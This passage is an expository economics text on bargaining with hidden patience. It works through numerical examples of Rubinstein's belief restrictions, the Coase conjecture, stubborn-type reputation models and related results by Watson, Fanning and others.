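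The patient-only rule rules out the equilibrium in which A gets 55%. Suppose B refuses its 45% and offers A 48%, keeping 52% for itself. The 52% arrives a month later, so today it is worth 42.6% to the impatient B, which would have done better to accept 45%, and 49.5% to the patient B, which gains by refusing. Only a patient B could want to make this offer, so A must conclude that B is patient. A then accepts the 48%, because by refusing it could get only 35.0% a month later. The patient B would therefore never accept 45%. The rule also removes the pointless two-month delay, because the threat of an equilibrium of this kind kept B from ending it early.

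### The theorem and its cutoff

With these conditions, the outcome depends on A's prior. Let x be the share A asks for, and y the share the patient B offers A a round later. They solve

1 - x = δ_1 (1 - y)

y = (1 - β_2) δ_A x + β_2 δ_A² y

The equation for x makes the impatient B indifferent between accepting A's offer and copying the patient B. The equation for y makes A indifferent between accepting y and asking for x again, while A is still unsure which B it faces. If A asks again, an impatient B accepts one round later, while a patient B refuses and offers y the round after that.

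Rubinstein's theorem has two cases, depending on how y compares with δ_A(1 - δ_2)/(1 - δ_A δ_2), the share A would get if B were proposing and A knew B to be patient.

If y is larger, A asks for x. The impatient B accepts at once. The patient B refuses and offers y in the next round, which A accepts.

If y is smaller, A asks for (1 - δ_2)/(1 - δ_A δ_2), which is what it would get if it knew B was patient. Both types of B accept immediately.

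So the talks never last beyond the second round. Rubinstein describes the equilibrium as "typically" unique, and Li explains that more than one can survive when the prior sits exactly on a threshold. With constant discount rates, solving for the prior at which the two cases meet gives

β_2* = (δ_2 - δ_1)/[(1 - δ_1) + δ_A(1 - δ_2)]

In the example, the cutoff is 58.8% with monthly offers. As offers become more frequent, it approaches (r_1 - r_2)/(r_1 + r_2), or 60%, which doesn't depend on A's own rate. If the patient B's rate were 15% a month instead of 5%, the cutoff would be only 14%, so A would nearly always concede at once, because A would gain little from separating two such similar types.

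If B is equally likely to be patient or impatient, the equations give x = 48.6% and y = 37.2%. A offers B 51.4%, and the impatient B accepts. The patient B refuses and a month later offers A 37.2%, keeping 62.8%, which is worth 59.7% today. A accepts. A's expected share over both cases is 41.2%, compared with the 35.0% it could get by treating B as patient from the start. A could also ask for 40.3%, the most the patient B would give up at once, but that is slightly less than 41.2%.

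The patient B would like to offer A only 31.7% instead of 37.2%, since A would accept 31.7% from a B it knew to be patient. But an impatient B would also like A to accept 31.7%, because 68.3% a month later is worth 55.9% to it, more than the 51.4% A had offered. The offer therefore leaves A's belief that B is patient at 50%, and A refuses, because asking for 48.6% again is worth 37.2% to it.

The both-gain rule also limits what A can ask. If A opened by asking for 55%, both types would refuse and offer A 37.2%. A could not treat this as a sign of impatience, so it would have to accept. Getting 37.2% a month late is worth less to A than the 41.2% it expects from asking for 48.6%.

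| Prior that B is patient | A asks for | Impatient B | Patient B | A's expected share, valued today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.2% | accepts 33.8% | refuses, keeps 41.3% a month later | 64.9% |
| 30% | 58.0% | accepts 42.0% | refuses, keeps 51.3% a month later | 53.8% |
| 50% | 48.6% | accepts 51.4% | refuses, keeps 62.8% a month later | 41.2% |
| 70% | 35.0% | accepts 65.0% | accepts 65.0% | 35.0% |

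The patient B does badly when A thinks patience is rare. At a prior of 10%, it reveals its type and still keeps only 41.3%, because A would have refused any tougher offer. The impatient B gains from A's doubt at every prior in the table, since it would get 30.1% if A knew its type.

When B controlled the timing, the shares were fixed and the length of the wait adjusted. Here the wait is fixed at one round, so the shares adjust. The earlier formula, t* = ln(b_2/b_1)/r_1, still holds. With b_1 at 51.4% and b_2 at 62.8%, it gives a wait of one month. With daily offers and even odds, A offers the impatient B 59.7%, and the patient B holds out one day for 60.1%. One day is enough to tell the types apart because copying the patient B would raise the impatient B's share by only 0.4 percentage points.

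Delay then wastes little of the surplus. When B is patient, the loss is 6.6% in the monthly version and about a quarter of 1% in the daily version, compared with about a fifth for the 3.5-month silence. So in Rubinstein's model the patient B does signal by delaying, but the model cannot explain a long strike unless the union and the employer can exchange offers only once every few months.

### A fixed cost per round

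Rubinstein also worked out the version with a fixed cost per round. Li cites Osborne and Rubinstein's *Bargaining and markets* (1990) for a detailed treatment. Suppose each round costs A 2% of the surplus and costs B either 4% (high-cost B) or 1% (low-cost B).

Multiple equilibria are a problem here too, but not at every prior. If A thinks the chance of a low-cost B is below a third, A gets at least about 98% of the surplus in every equilibrium, whatever it believes about surprising moves. Above a third, optimistic beliefs can support equilibria that give A anywhere from 2% to 97%.

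Rubinstein's conditions on beliefs pick one outcome for each prior, apart from the thresholds:

- Below a third, A asks for the whole surplus. The high-cost B accepts and gets nothing. The low-cost B refuses and offers A 96% in the next round, and A accepts.
- Between a third and a half, A asks for only 4%. The high-cost B accepts. The low-cost B refuses and offers A nothing, and A accepts even that.
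- Above a half, A asks for 1%, and both types accept.

If the prior probability that B has the low cost rises from 32% to 34%, A's expected payoff falls from 98% of the surplus to 2%. Suppose A asks for a share a. A high-cost B will accept rather than pay 4% for another round, so a low-cost B that wants to show its type must respond by offering a - 4%. If A refuses and asks for a again while still unsure of B's type, A pays 2% for the round. A then gets a from a high-cost B, or ends up 6% worse off with a low-cost B, after a further round and the lower offer. With a 30% chance of a low-cost B, asking again is worth a - 3.8%, so A refuses the offer and can raise its demand until it gets everything. With a 40% chance, asking again is worth a - 4.4%, so A accepts the offer, and B can push A's share down almost to nothing.

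This comparison does not depend on the size of a, so the demand can rise or fall to an extreme. With discounting, a bargainer loses more by waiting when it expects a larger share, so the split settles somewhere in the middle. A's expected payoff then changes smoothly at the cutoff, although the impatient B's share still jumps from 55.9% to 65.0%. The discounting version is the more believable guide because, although real parties do pay fees by the day, few negotiators would expect a two-point change in one side's belief to move nearly the whole surplus.

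The fixed-cost version shows how much the timing rules matter. Under Admati and Perry's rules, with a 30% chance of a low-cost B, the low-cost B would stay silent for 25 rounds instead of one, and then offer A nothing.

### Bikhchandani's alternative

Bikhchandani (1992), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information*, revisits Rubinstein's model under different conditions. He observes that optimistic beliefs support most of the equilibria in models where the informed party makes offers. To exclude these equilibria, he requires A's beliefs after unexpected moves to be *monotonic*.

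Rubinstein and Bikhchandani both wanted to stop A from treating every surprise as a sign of weakness, but their conditions lead to different outcomes. According to Abreu and colleagues, Bikhchandani works with fixed costs of waiting, and his conditions rule out all of Rubinstein's solutions. His conditions can also produce delay.

In the worked case with even odds, two reasonable-looking rules conflict. Under Rubinstein's conditions, a patient B that offers A 37.2% convinces A that it is patient, but if B offered 36%, A would still think the odds were even. A tougher offer is therefore weaker evidence of patience. Suppose instead that A must treat a tougher offer as at least as strong a sign of patience as a milder one. An offer of 36%, or of 31.7%, would then also convince A, and A would accept it. But the impatient B would want to make that offer too, and would no longer accept the 51.4%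 that A offers at the start. To keep the types apart, A would have to offer the impatient B more, or the patient B would have to wait longer.

Abreu and colleagues report that Bikhchandani's conditions guarantee an equilibrium only when A's waiting cost and B's two possible waiting costs are sufficiently similar. If the costs are far apart, the conditions may leave no equilibrium, and the model then predicts nothing. This is a serious limitation because A has most reason to care which type of B it faces when the two types' costs are far apart.

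### Which conditions to accept

The patient-only rule is the best justified. It is close to the forward-induction argument that Admati and Perry use, and it requires A only to notice who could gain from a move. If a bargainer turns down 45% to propose something that would suit only a patient party, a sensible opponent would infer that the bargainer is patient.

The weak point is that the rule makes A completely certain about B's patience even when the two types differ very little in what they lose by waiting. With monthly offers, the impatient B loses about 11% of the surplus by waiting a month for a 60% share, and the patient B loses about 3%. With daily offers, they lose 0.4% and 0.1% by waiting a day. An impatient B could easily misjudge its own interest by a few tenths of a percent, or refuse out of irritation, and A would then be wrong to become certain. The inference becomes less believable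 as offers become more frequent, and frequent offers are the case in which Rubinstein's delay disappears.

The both-gain rule is harder to defend in either form. A patient B loses less if A rejects an offer, so a patient B may make an offer more often than an impatient one even when both would like A to accept it. This undercuts the rule's rationale, which is that such an offer cannot tell the two types apart. A critic could therefore argue that A's belief should shift towards patience. Rubinstein's original wording allows this shift, but Li's tighter version forbids it.

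The rule that A never revises a firm belief seems odd if that belief can be mistaken. Suppose an impatient B makes a patient-looking counter-offer by accident, A refuses it, and B later offers A 60%. A must go on believing that B is patient, even though a B whom A believes to be patient would have no reason to offer so much. The rule makes the model easier to solve, but people do revise firm beliefs when new evidence contradicts them.

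Rubinstein's ban on hopeless offers matters most for the question of delay. Without it, a patient B might want to prove that it can wait by offering A nothing for several rounds. This would come close to the long silence in Admati and Perry's model, although A could still improve its own offer at each of its turns. Talks in Rubinstein's model end by the second round partly because the ban prevents this. Anyone studying whether hidden patience causes long delays has good reason to reject the ban.

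Instead of restricting beliefs after surprising moves, one can also suppose that either party might, with a tiny probability, be a stubborn type. When Abreu and colleagues do this with the simplest stubborn types, the parties agree almost at once, as in Rubinstein's solution, but the patient B does better than Rubinstein's conditions allow when A thinks patience is rare.

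## Why delay can vanish: rapid offers and stubborn bargainers

In Rubinstein's model, the patient B waits less when offers come faster. Economists who studied bargaining with hidden value found the same pattern, and their explanation does not depend on Rubinstein's conditions. If A can improve its offer quickly, B expects a better one almost at once. B then loses little by holding out, so a refusal is weak evidence of patience.

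### The Coase conjecture

In 1972 Ronald Coase considered what would happen if the United States government, the only seller of federal land, put it up for sale. The government would like to charge a high price. But as Wolitzky retells the argument, once the keenest buyers had paid, it would want to cut the price to sell to the rest, and then cut it again. Buyers who foresaw the cuts would refuse the high price. The *Coase conjecture* is that a seller who can change her price often enough sells almost immediately, at about the lowest value that any buyer puts on the good.

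The same difficulty arises with a single buyer whose value is hidden. The good is the one from Admati and Perry's game, worth nothing to the seller and either 100 or 40 to the buyer, and both sides discount at 10% a month. Here, though, the seller makes all the offers, one a day, and the buyer can only accept or refuse. The seller thinks there is a 90% chance that his value is 100. If she could commit to one price forever, she would ask for 100, and her expected revenue would be 90.

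Since she cannot, her opening price depends on what she will do later, and we can find it by working backwards from 40, the lowest price she will ever ask. Suppose she can ask for 40 now or hold out for one more day. A high-value buyer who expects to pay 40 tomorrow will pay up to 40.2 today, because a day's wait costs him about 0.2. If she asks for 40.2, she gains 0.2 when his value is high and loses a day's interest on 40, or 0.13, when it is low. Holding out is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of a high value is above 40%. Halving the time between offers halves both the gain and the loss, so the threshold stays at 40%.

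Repeating this reasoning gives five daily offers: 40.8, 40.6, 40.4, 40.2 and 40. High-value buyers accept at random along the way, so each refusal lowers the seller's estimate of the probability that the value is high, from 90% to about 78%, then 64%, 40% and zero. The number of refusals hardly depends on how quickly she can make offers, so faster offers end the talks sooner.

| Time between offers | Opening price | Time until the price reaches 40 |
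|---|---|---|
| A month | 55.6 | 3 months |
| A day | 40.8 | 4 days |
| An hour | 40.03 | 4 hours |

In the daily version, a high-value buyer who refuses every offer until the price reaches 40 reduces his gain of 60 by only about 0.8. The seller therefore cannot get him to reveal his value by making him wait.

Even a slight doubt about the buyer's value can also lower the price sharply. If the seller were certain that the value was 100, she would ask for 100 and get it. If she thought there was one chance in a thousand that it was 40, she would open at 42.5 with daily offers and reach 40 within 13 days. With hourly offers, she would open at 40.1. A tiny chance of the strongest type, the buyer with a value of 40, has this effect because it gives every high-value buyer someone to imitate. He has no reason to pay 100 when he knows the seller will give up on that price within days.

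### How far the conjecture reaches

The argument extends to a buyer whose value could lie anywhere in a range, and Wolitzky gives the intuition. If the seller names many prices in the first week, there is at least one that the buyer is very unlikely to accept. The seller could skip that price and collect all her later profits one round sooner. She would lose only the small gap between that price and the next, and only if the buyer would have accepted the higher one. She therefore always wants to cut prices faster, unless she has hardly any profit left to collect.

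Wolitzky solves the case in which every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely. A seller who could commit to a price would ask for 50. If she can't commit and the discount rate is 10% a month, his formula gives an opening price of 24 with monthly offers, 5.5 with daily offers and 1.2 with hourly offers.

When the buyer's value may be arbitrarily close to the seller's own, as in this case, the conjecture needs an extra condition, stationarity. Each time the price reaches a new low, the buyer must respond to that price alone. Without this condition, the Coasean outcome can serve as a threat. The seller cuts her price very slowly because she expects that if she ever cut it faster, the buyer would from then on wait for a price near zero. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere proved in 1989 that such threats can support almost any profit up to the one she would earn with full commitment. The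 example with values of 100 and 40 has no such equilibria, because its last price is fixed and determines everything else.

The conjecture also fails if the buyer can leave and get something elsewhere. Suppose the buyer in the first example has an outside offer worth 5 to him. The seller will never let the lowest-value buyer still bargaining make a profit of more than 5, so that buyer gains nothing by staying and leaves at the start. She then faces only the high-value buyer and asks him for 95, which he pays. Wolitzky credits this argument to several papers, including one by Board and Pycia from 2014. The seller keeps the bargaining power that Coase expected her to lose, and there is again no delay, but she and the low-value buyer lose a deal worth 40.

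Patience strengthens B's position only if B can make offers of its own. If A made every offer, even a patient B would accept almost nothing today rather than wait for another offer of almost nothing. But once B can make offers, A may draw conclusions from them about B's patience, and the many equilibria of Rubinstein's 1985 model return.

In *On Delay in Bargaining with One-Sided Uncertainty*, Gul and Sonnenschein (1988) studied alternating offers when only one side's value is hidden. They showed that the assumptions behind earlier explanations of delay in this setting allow delay only to the extent that the time between offers is significant. According to Abreu and colleagues, the uninformed side in Gul and Sonnenschein's solutions does as badly as if it were certain to face the strongest possible opponent, and the outcome jumps as it does in the example.

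Their result does not apply to Admati and Perry's model, in which the seller cannot interrupt the buyer's silence. Without that rule, a long wait can signal patience only if something else stops the seller from improving her offer.

### Doubt about what the other side knows

One such obstacle is uncertainty about how much the seller knows. In *Uncertainty about Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining* (Feinberg and Skrzypacz, 2005), the seller may have learned that the buyer's value is high, and the buyer does not know whether she has. The seller makes all the offers, and both know that a deal is worth making.

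To see why this brings delay back, suppose three situations are equally likely. In the first, the buyer's value is 100 and the seller knows it. In the second, it is 100 and she does not know it. In the third, it is 40 and she does not know it. Now suppose that the parties always agree almost immediately:

- A seller who knows the value is 100 can expect about 100.
- A seller who does not know can copy her, collect 100 if the value is high, and drop quickly to 40 if it is not. She can expect at least 70.
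- A high-value buyer can refuse for a short while and pay about 40 if the seller turns out not to know. He can expect at least half of 60, or 30.

If agreement were immediate, the seller would expect at least 80 and the buyer at least 20, averaged over the three situations. These add up to 100, but the deal is worth only 80 on average, so there must be some delay, however quickly the seller can make offers.

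In the equilibrium that Feinberg and Skrzypacz construct, the informed seller raises her price towards 100 as the buyer refuses. The uninformed seller copies her for a while, then drops to 40 at a random point. The low-value buyer accepts only 40. The high-value buyer sometimes accepts a higher price and sometimes refuses, imitating the low-value buyer, until he is certain that the seller knows his value.

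The result depends on the intuitive criterion, a form of forward induction, and on the restriction that once a party has fully revealed what it knows, bargaining continues as if that had been common knowledge all along. Without some restriction of this kind, the buyer could treat any high price as proof that the seller is uninformed, and the delay would disappear.

For delay to survive frequent offers, the better-informed seller must also be completely certain of the buyer's value. If she is only 99.9% sure that it is 100, delay vanishes as offers become more frequent. Because of the jump described above, she would open at 42.5 in the daily example, so she gains almost nothing by holding out. Total certainty is plausible if, say, she has seen the buyer's internal accounts, but much less so if she relies on a good guess. The buyer in this model hides his value, not his patience. With hidden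 patience, B would wonder whether A has discovered its discount rate, and Feinberg and Skrzypacz do not prove that this doubt has the same effect.

### Bargainers who might never give in

In a 2000 model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, the uncertainty is instead about whether a bargainer is a *stubborn type*, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less, such as a union leader whose members have bound him to one figure. Each side has a small probability of being this type. A rational bargainer can make the same demand and hope that the other side takes it for stubborn. A bargainer's *reputation* is the probability the other side assigns to its being stubborn.

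This approach avoids the choice of beliefs that was a problem in Rubinstein's model. The model specifies in advance what stubborn types do, so any other move shows that the bargainer is rational. Wolitzky explains why a bargainer who reveals this might as well give in. Suppose A has shown that it is rational, while B demands 60% and might still be stubborn. A holds out only in the hope that B will drop its demand, and the longer B insists, the more certain A becomes that it never will. So there is a last date by which A gives in. Shortly before that date, B can get its 60% by insisting a little longer, so A can gain very little by waiting. For A to wait through half of the remaining time, the chance that B drops its demand in that half must exceed some fixed level. The same holds for half of what then remains, and so on. Since these chances cannot add up to more than 1, the last date cannot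 be far off, and when offers are frequent A gives in almost at once.

Changing one's demand is therefore practically the same as accepting the other side's, and the talks turn into a war of attrition. Abreu and Gul find that a bargainer is more likely to win if it is patient, if it asks for less, and if the other side thinks it likely to be stubborn. If stubborn types become very rare on both sides, and their demands vary enough for a rational bargainer to copy almost any figure, the parties agree at once. The split is then the one from Rubinstein's 1982 model, r_B/(r_A + r_B) for A. This holds even if one side can make offers a hundred times as often as the other. But if there are only a few demands to copy, delay is substantial.

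Their argument requires stubborn types to be transparent, as Wolitzky notes. It can fail if some stubborn types hold out until a certain date and then accept anything, because A may want to wait for that date.

### The contest when B's patience is hidden

In section 2 of their 2015 paper, Abreu and colleagues add stubborn types to the running example. A demands a share a, B answers with a demand b for itself, and the demands add up to more than 1. Either side can then give in at any moment. A gets 1 - b by giving in, and B gets 1 - a.

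Each side must give in at just the rate that makes the other willing to wait. Suppose A waits a short time dt. It loses interest on the 1 - b that it could have had, which comes to r_A(1 - b)dt. If B gives in during that time, A gains the amount in dispute, a + b - 1. A is therefore indifferent between waiting and giving in if B concedes at the rate

λ_B = r_A(1 - b)/(a + b - 1)

By the same reasoning, A must concede at the following rate to keep a B with discount rate r_k indifferent, where k is 1 for the impatient type and 2 for the patient one:

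λ_A,k = r_k(1 - a)/(a + b - 1)

If both sides demand 60%, 20% is in dispute and each side can get 40% by giving in. With the usual rates, λ_B is 0.2 a month, λ_A,1 is 0.4 and λ_A,2 is 0.1. A must concede four times as fast to keep the impatient B in the contest as to keep the patient one.

A cannot keep both types of B indifferent at once, so the contest has two phases. In the first, A concedes at a rate of 0.4 a month. This leaves the impatient B indifferent between conceding and waiting, so it gives in at a random moment, while the patient B strictly prefers to wait. Once every impatient B would have given in, A slows to 0.1 a month and the patient B starts to give in. B concedes at λ_B = 0.2 a month throughout. Because stubborn types never concede, each side's reputation for stubbornness grows at the rate at which that side concedes. After t months, B's reputation has been multiplied by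 e^(λ_B t). A's also grows exponentially, at 0.4 a month in the first phase and 0.1 in the second.

Both reputations must reach 100% at the same moment, because no rational bargainer goes on holding out against an opponent it knows to be stubborn. In general they would not do so unaided. Suppose that, after the demands, each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn and B has a 10% chance of being patient, which leaves 89% for the impatient B. If nobody gave in at the start, A's reputation would reach 100% after 12.9 months and B's after 23.0 months. B is losing the race, and closes the gap by giving in immediately with probability

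1 - L^(-1/λ_A,1), where L = z_A^(λ_B) / [(z_B + β_2)^(λ_A,1 - λ_A,2) × z_B^(λ_A,2)]

In this formula, z_A and z_B are the probabilities that A and B are stubborn, and β_2 is the probability that B is patient, all evaluated after the demands are made. In the example, L is 1.22 and the probability is 0.396. Only an impatient B gives in at the start, so if B does not give in then, B is more likely than before to be patient or stubborn.

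| A's beliefs about B, and B's about A | After the demands | After B fails to give in at once | Month 8.5 | Month 20.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is impatient | 89% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| B is patient | 10% | 16.6% | 90.9% | 0% |
| B is stubborn | 1% | 1.7% | 9.1% | 100% |
| A is stubborn | 1% | 1% | 30.2% | 100% |

The first phase ends after 8.5 months and the second after 20.5. About 40% of contests end immediately, half are over within ten days, and fewer than one in 200 reach the second phase.

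Waiting reveals patience here, but slowly. After three months of refusals, the probability A assigns to B being patient has risen only from 17% to 30%. In present value, the patient B expects 53% of the surplus, the impatient B 40%, and A about 48%. The patient B does better because A must give in quickly enough to keep an impatient B waiting, and a patient B loses less while waiting for the same concession.

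### When stubborn bargainers are rare

Abreu and colleagues are mainly interested in what happens when stubborn types become very unlikely, so that they serve only to select one equilibrium. With the demands at 60% each and the chance of a patient B at 10%, the winner changes:

| Chance that each side is stubborn | Who gives in at once | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | B | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | A | 1.5% |
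| 1 in 10,000 | A | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | A | 97% |

The impatient B drives the result only in the first phase, whose length depends mostly on how common impatient Bs are. If nobody gives in at the start, B concedes at a rate of 0.2 a month, and nine-tenths of all possible Bs have conceded after about 11.5 months. Making stubborn types rarer does not lengthen this phase, but it does lengthen the second, because a reputation that starts at one in a million takes much longer to reach certainty. B's reputation would take 69 months. A's would grow quickly for 11.5 months, then at only 0.1 a month, and reach certainty after 104 months. Because A's reputation would now reach certainty later than B's, A must give in at the start.

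As stubborn types become rarer still, A would spend nearly the whole contest facing the patient B, even if nine Bs in ten are impatient. The patient type then determines who wins, and the impatient type's discount rate and probability don't matter. A gives in at once with a probability approaching 1 if λ_B exceeds λ_A,2, and B does so if λ_A,2 exceeds λ_B.

Both sides take this into account when they choose their demands. The highest demand with which B can still win is just below

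1 - (r_2/r_A)(1 - a)

provided this is more than the 1 - a that B could have by simply accepting. When A demands 60%, both types of B therefore answer with nearly 80%, and A accepts the remaining 20%. A loses by being greedy, because a B that could get only 40% by giving in loses little interest by refusing.

| A demands | B's answer | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | demands nearly 80% | 20% |
| 50% | demands nearly 75% | 25% |
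| 33.3% | accepts 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 20% | accepts 80% | 20% |

A does best by asking for a third, which is its share in Rubinstein's 1982 model when it knows B is patient. Both types of B get about two-thirds, and the parties agree almost at once with high probability. This is the Coasean outcome in a model with hidden patience. Delay disappears because the side that would lose the contest gives in at the start.

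A patient B cannot signal its patience by staying silent at the outset either. The stubborn types in this version all state their demands immediately, so a B that kept quiet would reveal that it was rational and lose the contest. Abreu and colleagues get lasting delay only when they add stubborn types that pause before speaking, because a B that keeps quiet could then be one of them, and its silence no longer reveals that it is rational.

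Rubinstein's 1985 conditions also lead to agreement with hardly any delay when offers are rapid, but not always on the same terms as when stubborn types are very rare. With a prior of 10% that B is patient, A gets about 62% of the surplus under Rubinstein's conditions and 33% with very rare stubborn types, and the patient B gets the rest. The terms are the same when the prior is above 60%, where Rubinstein's A also treats every B as patient. As the prior falls from 60% to zero, A's share under Rubinstein's conditions rises smoothly from one-third to two-thirds. With very rare stubborn types, it stays at one-third for any prior above zero and jumps to two-thirds at zero.

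The jump is a reason to treat the limit with care. The limit requires stubborn bargainers to be far rarer than patient ones. In the example, where one B in ten was patient, B was the weaker party when one bargainer in a hundred was stubborn. Even when one in ten thousand was stubborn, A gave in at once only about two times in three. Negotiators who meet stubborn opponents at these rates have little reason to expect the Coasean terms, or the absence of delay, from this argument.

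### Hidden costs of production

With some kinds of hidden information, delay remains even when bargainers may be stubborn. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) studies a buyer who makes the first offer without knowing the seller's production cost. Each side has a very small probability of being stubborn.

Suppose a good is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller either 10 or 70 to make. Both discount at the same rate, so if the buyer knew the seller's cost, they would split the gain evenly, at a price of 55 or 85. She can offer 85, which both types of seller accept, and keep 15. Or she can offer 55, which only the low-cost seller accepts. The high-cost seller would lose 15 at that price, so he will never accept it, and she knows this. He can therefore demand 100, which would give him the whole gain.

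The buyer must wait long enough before accepting a price of 100 that the low-cost seller does not demand it too. He would gain 90 at that price and 45 by accepting 55, so the delay must make the 90 worth no more than 45 to him. This uses up half the value of the deal, the same loss as a fixed wait of 6.9 months at a discount rate of 10% a month. The buyer does not mind waiting, because she gains nothing at a price of 100 whenever she pays it. On these numbers, she does better by offering 55 than 85 if the chance that the seller has a low cost is above a third.

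Pei and Vairo show that this kind of delay arises only if the two possible costs are far enough apart and the low cost is likely enough. If the costs were 10 and 30, the high-cost seller would refuse forever only offers below 30. The low-cost seller would respond to such an offer by demanding about 80, and the buyer would soon give in. She does better by offering 65, which both types accept.

When B's patience is hidden, A cannot make an offer that only one type of B would refuse forever, because both types prefer any positive share to no deal. The patient B loses less by waiting, but it would still eventually give in to an opponent it believed was stubborn. It therefore lacks the natural commitment of a high-cost seller, who would never accept a price below its cost.

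The contrast depends on assumptions about costs and stubborn types. Pei and Vairo allow a stubborn seller who demands the entire gain and assume that the two costs differ sharply, for example because one producer has adopted a new technology and another has not. According to them, a contemporary paper by Jack Fanning finds that bargaining is efficient when the informed side's value or cost comes from a finely spaced range and no rational type is indifferent between accepting and rejecting any stubborn type's offer.

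## Hidden patience on both sides, changing costs and outside information

So far only B's cost of waiting has been hidden, but in many negotiations A's is hidden too. For example, a union may not know how long an employer's cash will last, and the employer may not know how long the union's strike fund will last. In Cramton's two-sided model, the hidden information was what the good was worth to each side. Watson's *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1998) instead hides both discount rates, in a game where A and B take turns making offers, as in Rubinstein's.

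### What two secrets allow

Watson works out the full set of payoffs that can arise in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2013), in *Relative Concerns and Delays in Bargaining with Private Information*, give the limits of this set when offers follow each other rapidly. If we calculate what A would get when both rates are known, A's payoff can range from what the most impatient A would get from the most patient B to what the most patient A would get from the most impatient B.

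Suppose either side's rate could be anything from 5% to 20% a month. Each side's payoff then lies between 20% (5/25) and 80% (20/25) of the surplus. When everyone knew that A's rate was 10%, the limits were one-third and two-thirds.

The limits on payoffs also limit delay. A party has no reason to hold out for its best possible share once so much time would pass that it would do better to take its worst possible share today. If both sides' rates lie in the same range, that time is

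D = ln(r_high/r_low)/r_low

for the most patient type. In the example it is ln 4/0.05, or 27.7 months. When only B's rate was hidden, A would have run out of reasons to wait after 6.9 months, so A's secret makes the longest possible standoff four times as long. The same calculation for a party with a rate of 20% gives 6.9 months. Such a party would not plan to wait longer than that, so a bargainer who sets out to hold firm for a year must be more patient.

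Mauleon and Vannetelbosch treat the longest possible delay as a good proxy, on average, for the actual delay. That is hard to accept, because immediate agreement is often possible under the same conditions. The limit can also be very loose. With annual rates between 4% and 32%, they calculate a maximum of about 50. They describe this as days, but annual rates give delays in years, and 50 years is longer than anyone would expect a negotiation to last.

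They focus mainly on a bargainer who dislikes unequal splits. A stronger dislike shortens the maximum delay, because she gives in more readily and her opponent has less to gain by holding out. In the same example, the maximum delay falls from about 50 years to 32 when her dislike is as strong as their model allows.

Watson's main result concerns bargainers who are almost sure of each other's discount rates. If A and B are both known to discount at 10% a month, they split the surplus evenly. If A thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that B's rate is 5% instead, B gains practically nothing. But if A thinks there is the same small chance that B's rate is 20%, B gets only a third of the surplus in some equilibria.

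To profit from the slight chance of being patient, an ordinary B would have to refuse A's offer and pass for the rare patient type. If ordinary Bs did this, nearly every refusal would come from one of them, and A would not be convinced. The slight chance of being impatient can hurt B, however, because A treats any unexpected refusal as a sign of impatience. B accepts a third to avoid being taken for impatient, so A never sees a refusal that could prove the belief wrong.

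This result differs from the one for very rare stubborn bargainers, where any positive chance that B was patient was enough to win B two-thirds. In that model, B could imitate a bargainer who never gives in, and A lost a long contest against the patient type. Watson's model has no stubborn bargainers to imitate. Whether a slight chance of being patient helps a bargainer therefore depends on whether people also believe that some bargainers never give in.

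### When a higher cost of waiting helps

Watson's limits move in a party's favor when its possible discount rates fall. Fudenberg and Tirole's *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (1983) contains an exception mentioned earlier, a two-period game in which a bargainer gains from a higher cost of delay.

The earlier sale, in which the buyer's value is either 100 or 40, shows how this can happen. Suppose the two values are equally likely, and the seller makes one offer now and, if the buyer refuses, a last offer later. Waiting for the last offer reduces the value of whatever she gets by 10%.

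Suppose that waiting costs the buyer 10% too. A high-value buyer who expected a final price of 40 would pay at most 46 now, since a gain of 60 later is worth 54 to him. Asking for 46 and then 40 would earn the seller 41 on average, but asking for 100 both times earns her 46.7. A high-value buyer accepts her first offer about one time in three. If he accepted more often, she would no longer be willing to insist on 100 at the end. The high-value buyer gains nothing, and a low-value buyer never gets the good.

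If waiting instead costs the buyer 40%, a high-value buyer will pay up to 64 now to avoid waiting for a price of 40. The seller asks for 64 and then 40, which earns her 50 on average. The high-value buyer gains 36, and the low-value buyer gets the good in the end. Being known to be impatient helps the buyer because it makes a moderate opening price worthwhile for the seller. It also removes the risk that they fail to agree.

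The example shows that a bargainer may prefer an opponent who can profit from a quick deal to one who has nothing to lose by insisting. But it depends on there being a last offer, and the hidden fact is the buyer's value. It therefore doesn't show that an impatient B would want A to discover its rate in the games where patience is hidden.

### Waiting for news about costs

Waiting costs can also change while the parties talk. A striking union may learn next month whether another union will lend it money, and the employer may learn whether it has won a big order. Neither side knows yet how these events will turn out, so neither is hiding anything about them.

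*No compromise* (Fanning, 2018) studies uncertainty about future costs when each side might be stubborn. Rational bargainers may demand almost the whole surplus and then wait, and only news about future costs ends the deadlock. This remains true even as the probability of stubborn types approaches zero, but Abreu and colleagues found almost immediate agreement in that case when costs were fixed.

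Both sides would gain from an immediate compromise. Neither proposes one, because doing so would make waiting more attractive to the other side.

Suppose A and B both discount at 5% a month and each demands 95% of the surplus. In four months, both will learn which side is about to run short of cash, and A and B are equally likely to be that side. Its discount rate will jump to 100% a month, and it will give in at once and accept the remaining 5%. Each side therefore has an even chance of getting 95% or 5%, an average of 50%. Because that comes four months late, it is worth 41% today, less than the 50% each would get from an even split now.

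Suppose A opens by demanding only half. B could accept the other half, or demand 95% and wait. If the news is bad for A, B gets its 95%. If the news is bad for B, B takes the 50% that A's demand still leaves it, instead of 5%. A's moderate demand therefore insures B against bad news at A's expense. Waiting is now worth 59% to B, so B refuses the 50%.

| A's opening demand | B's payoff from accepting now | B's payoff from waiting | What A can expect |
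|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 41% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 23% |
| 34% | 66% | 66% | 34% |

To get an agreement at once, A would have to offer B 66% of the surplus and keep 34%, less than the 41% it expects from the standoff. B is in the same position, so both demand 95%, wait four months and together lose 18% of the surplus.

A could not escape by returning to its demand for 95% after good news, because the change would show that it was not stubborn.

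The news has to be close enough to be worth waiting for. In this example, if it were more than about five months away, A would do better to offer B enough to agree immediately. At half the discount rate, the limit would be about ten months, so more patient parties will hold out for more distant news. But the delay doesn't show which side is more patient, since both have the same discount rate until the news arrives. In Fanning's model, the only thing either side hides is whether it is stubborn.

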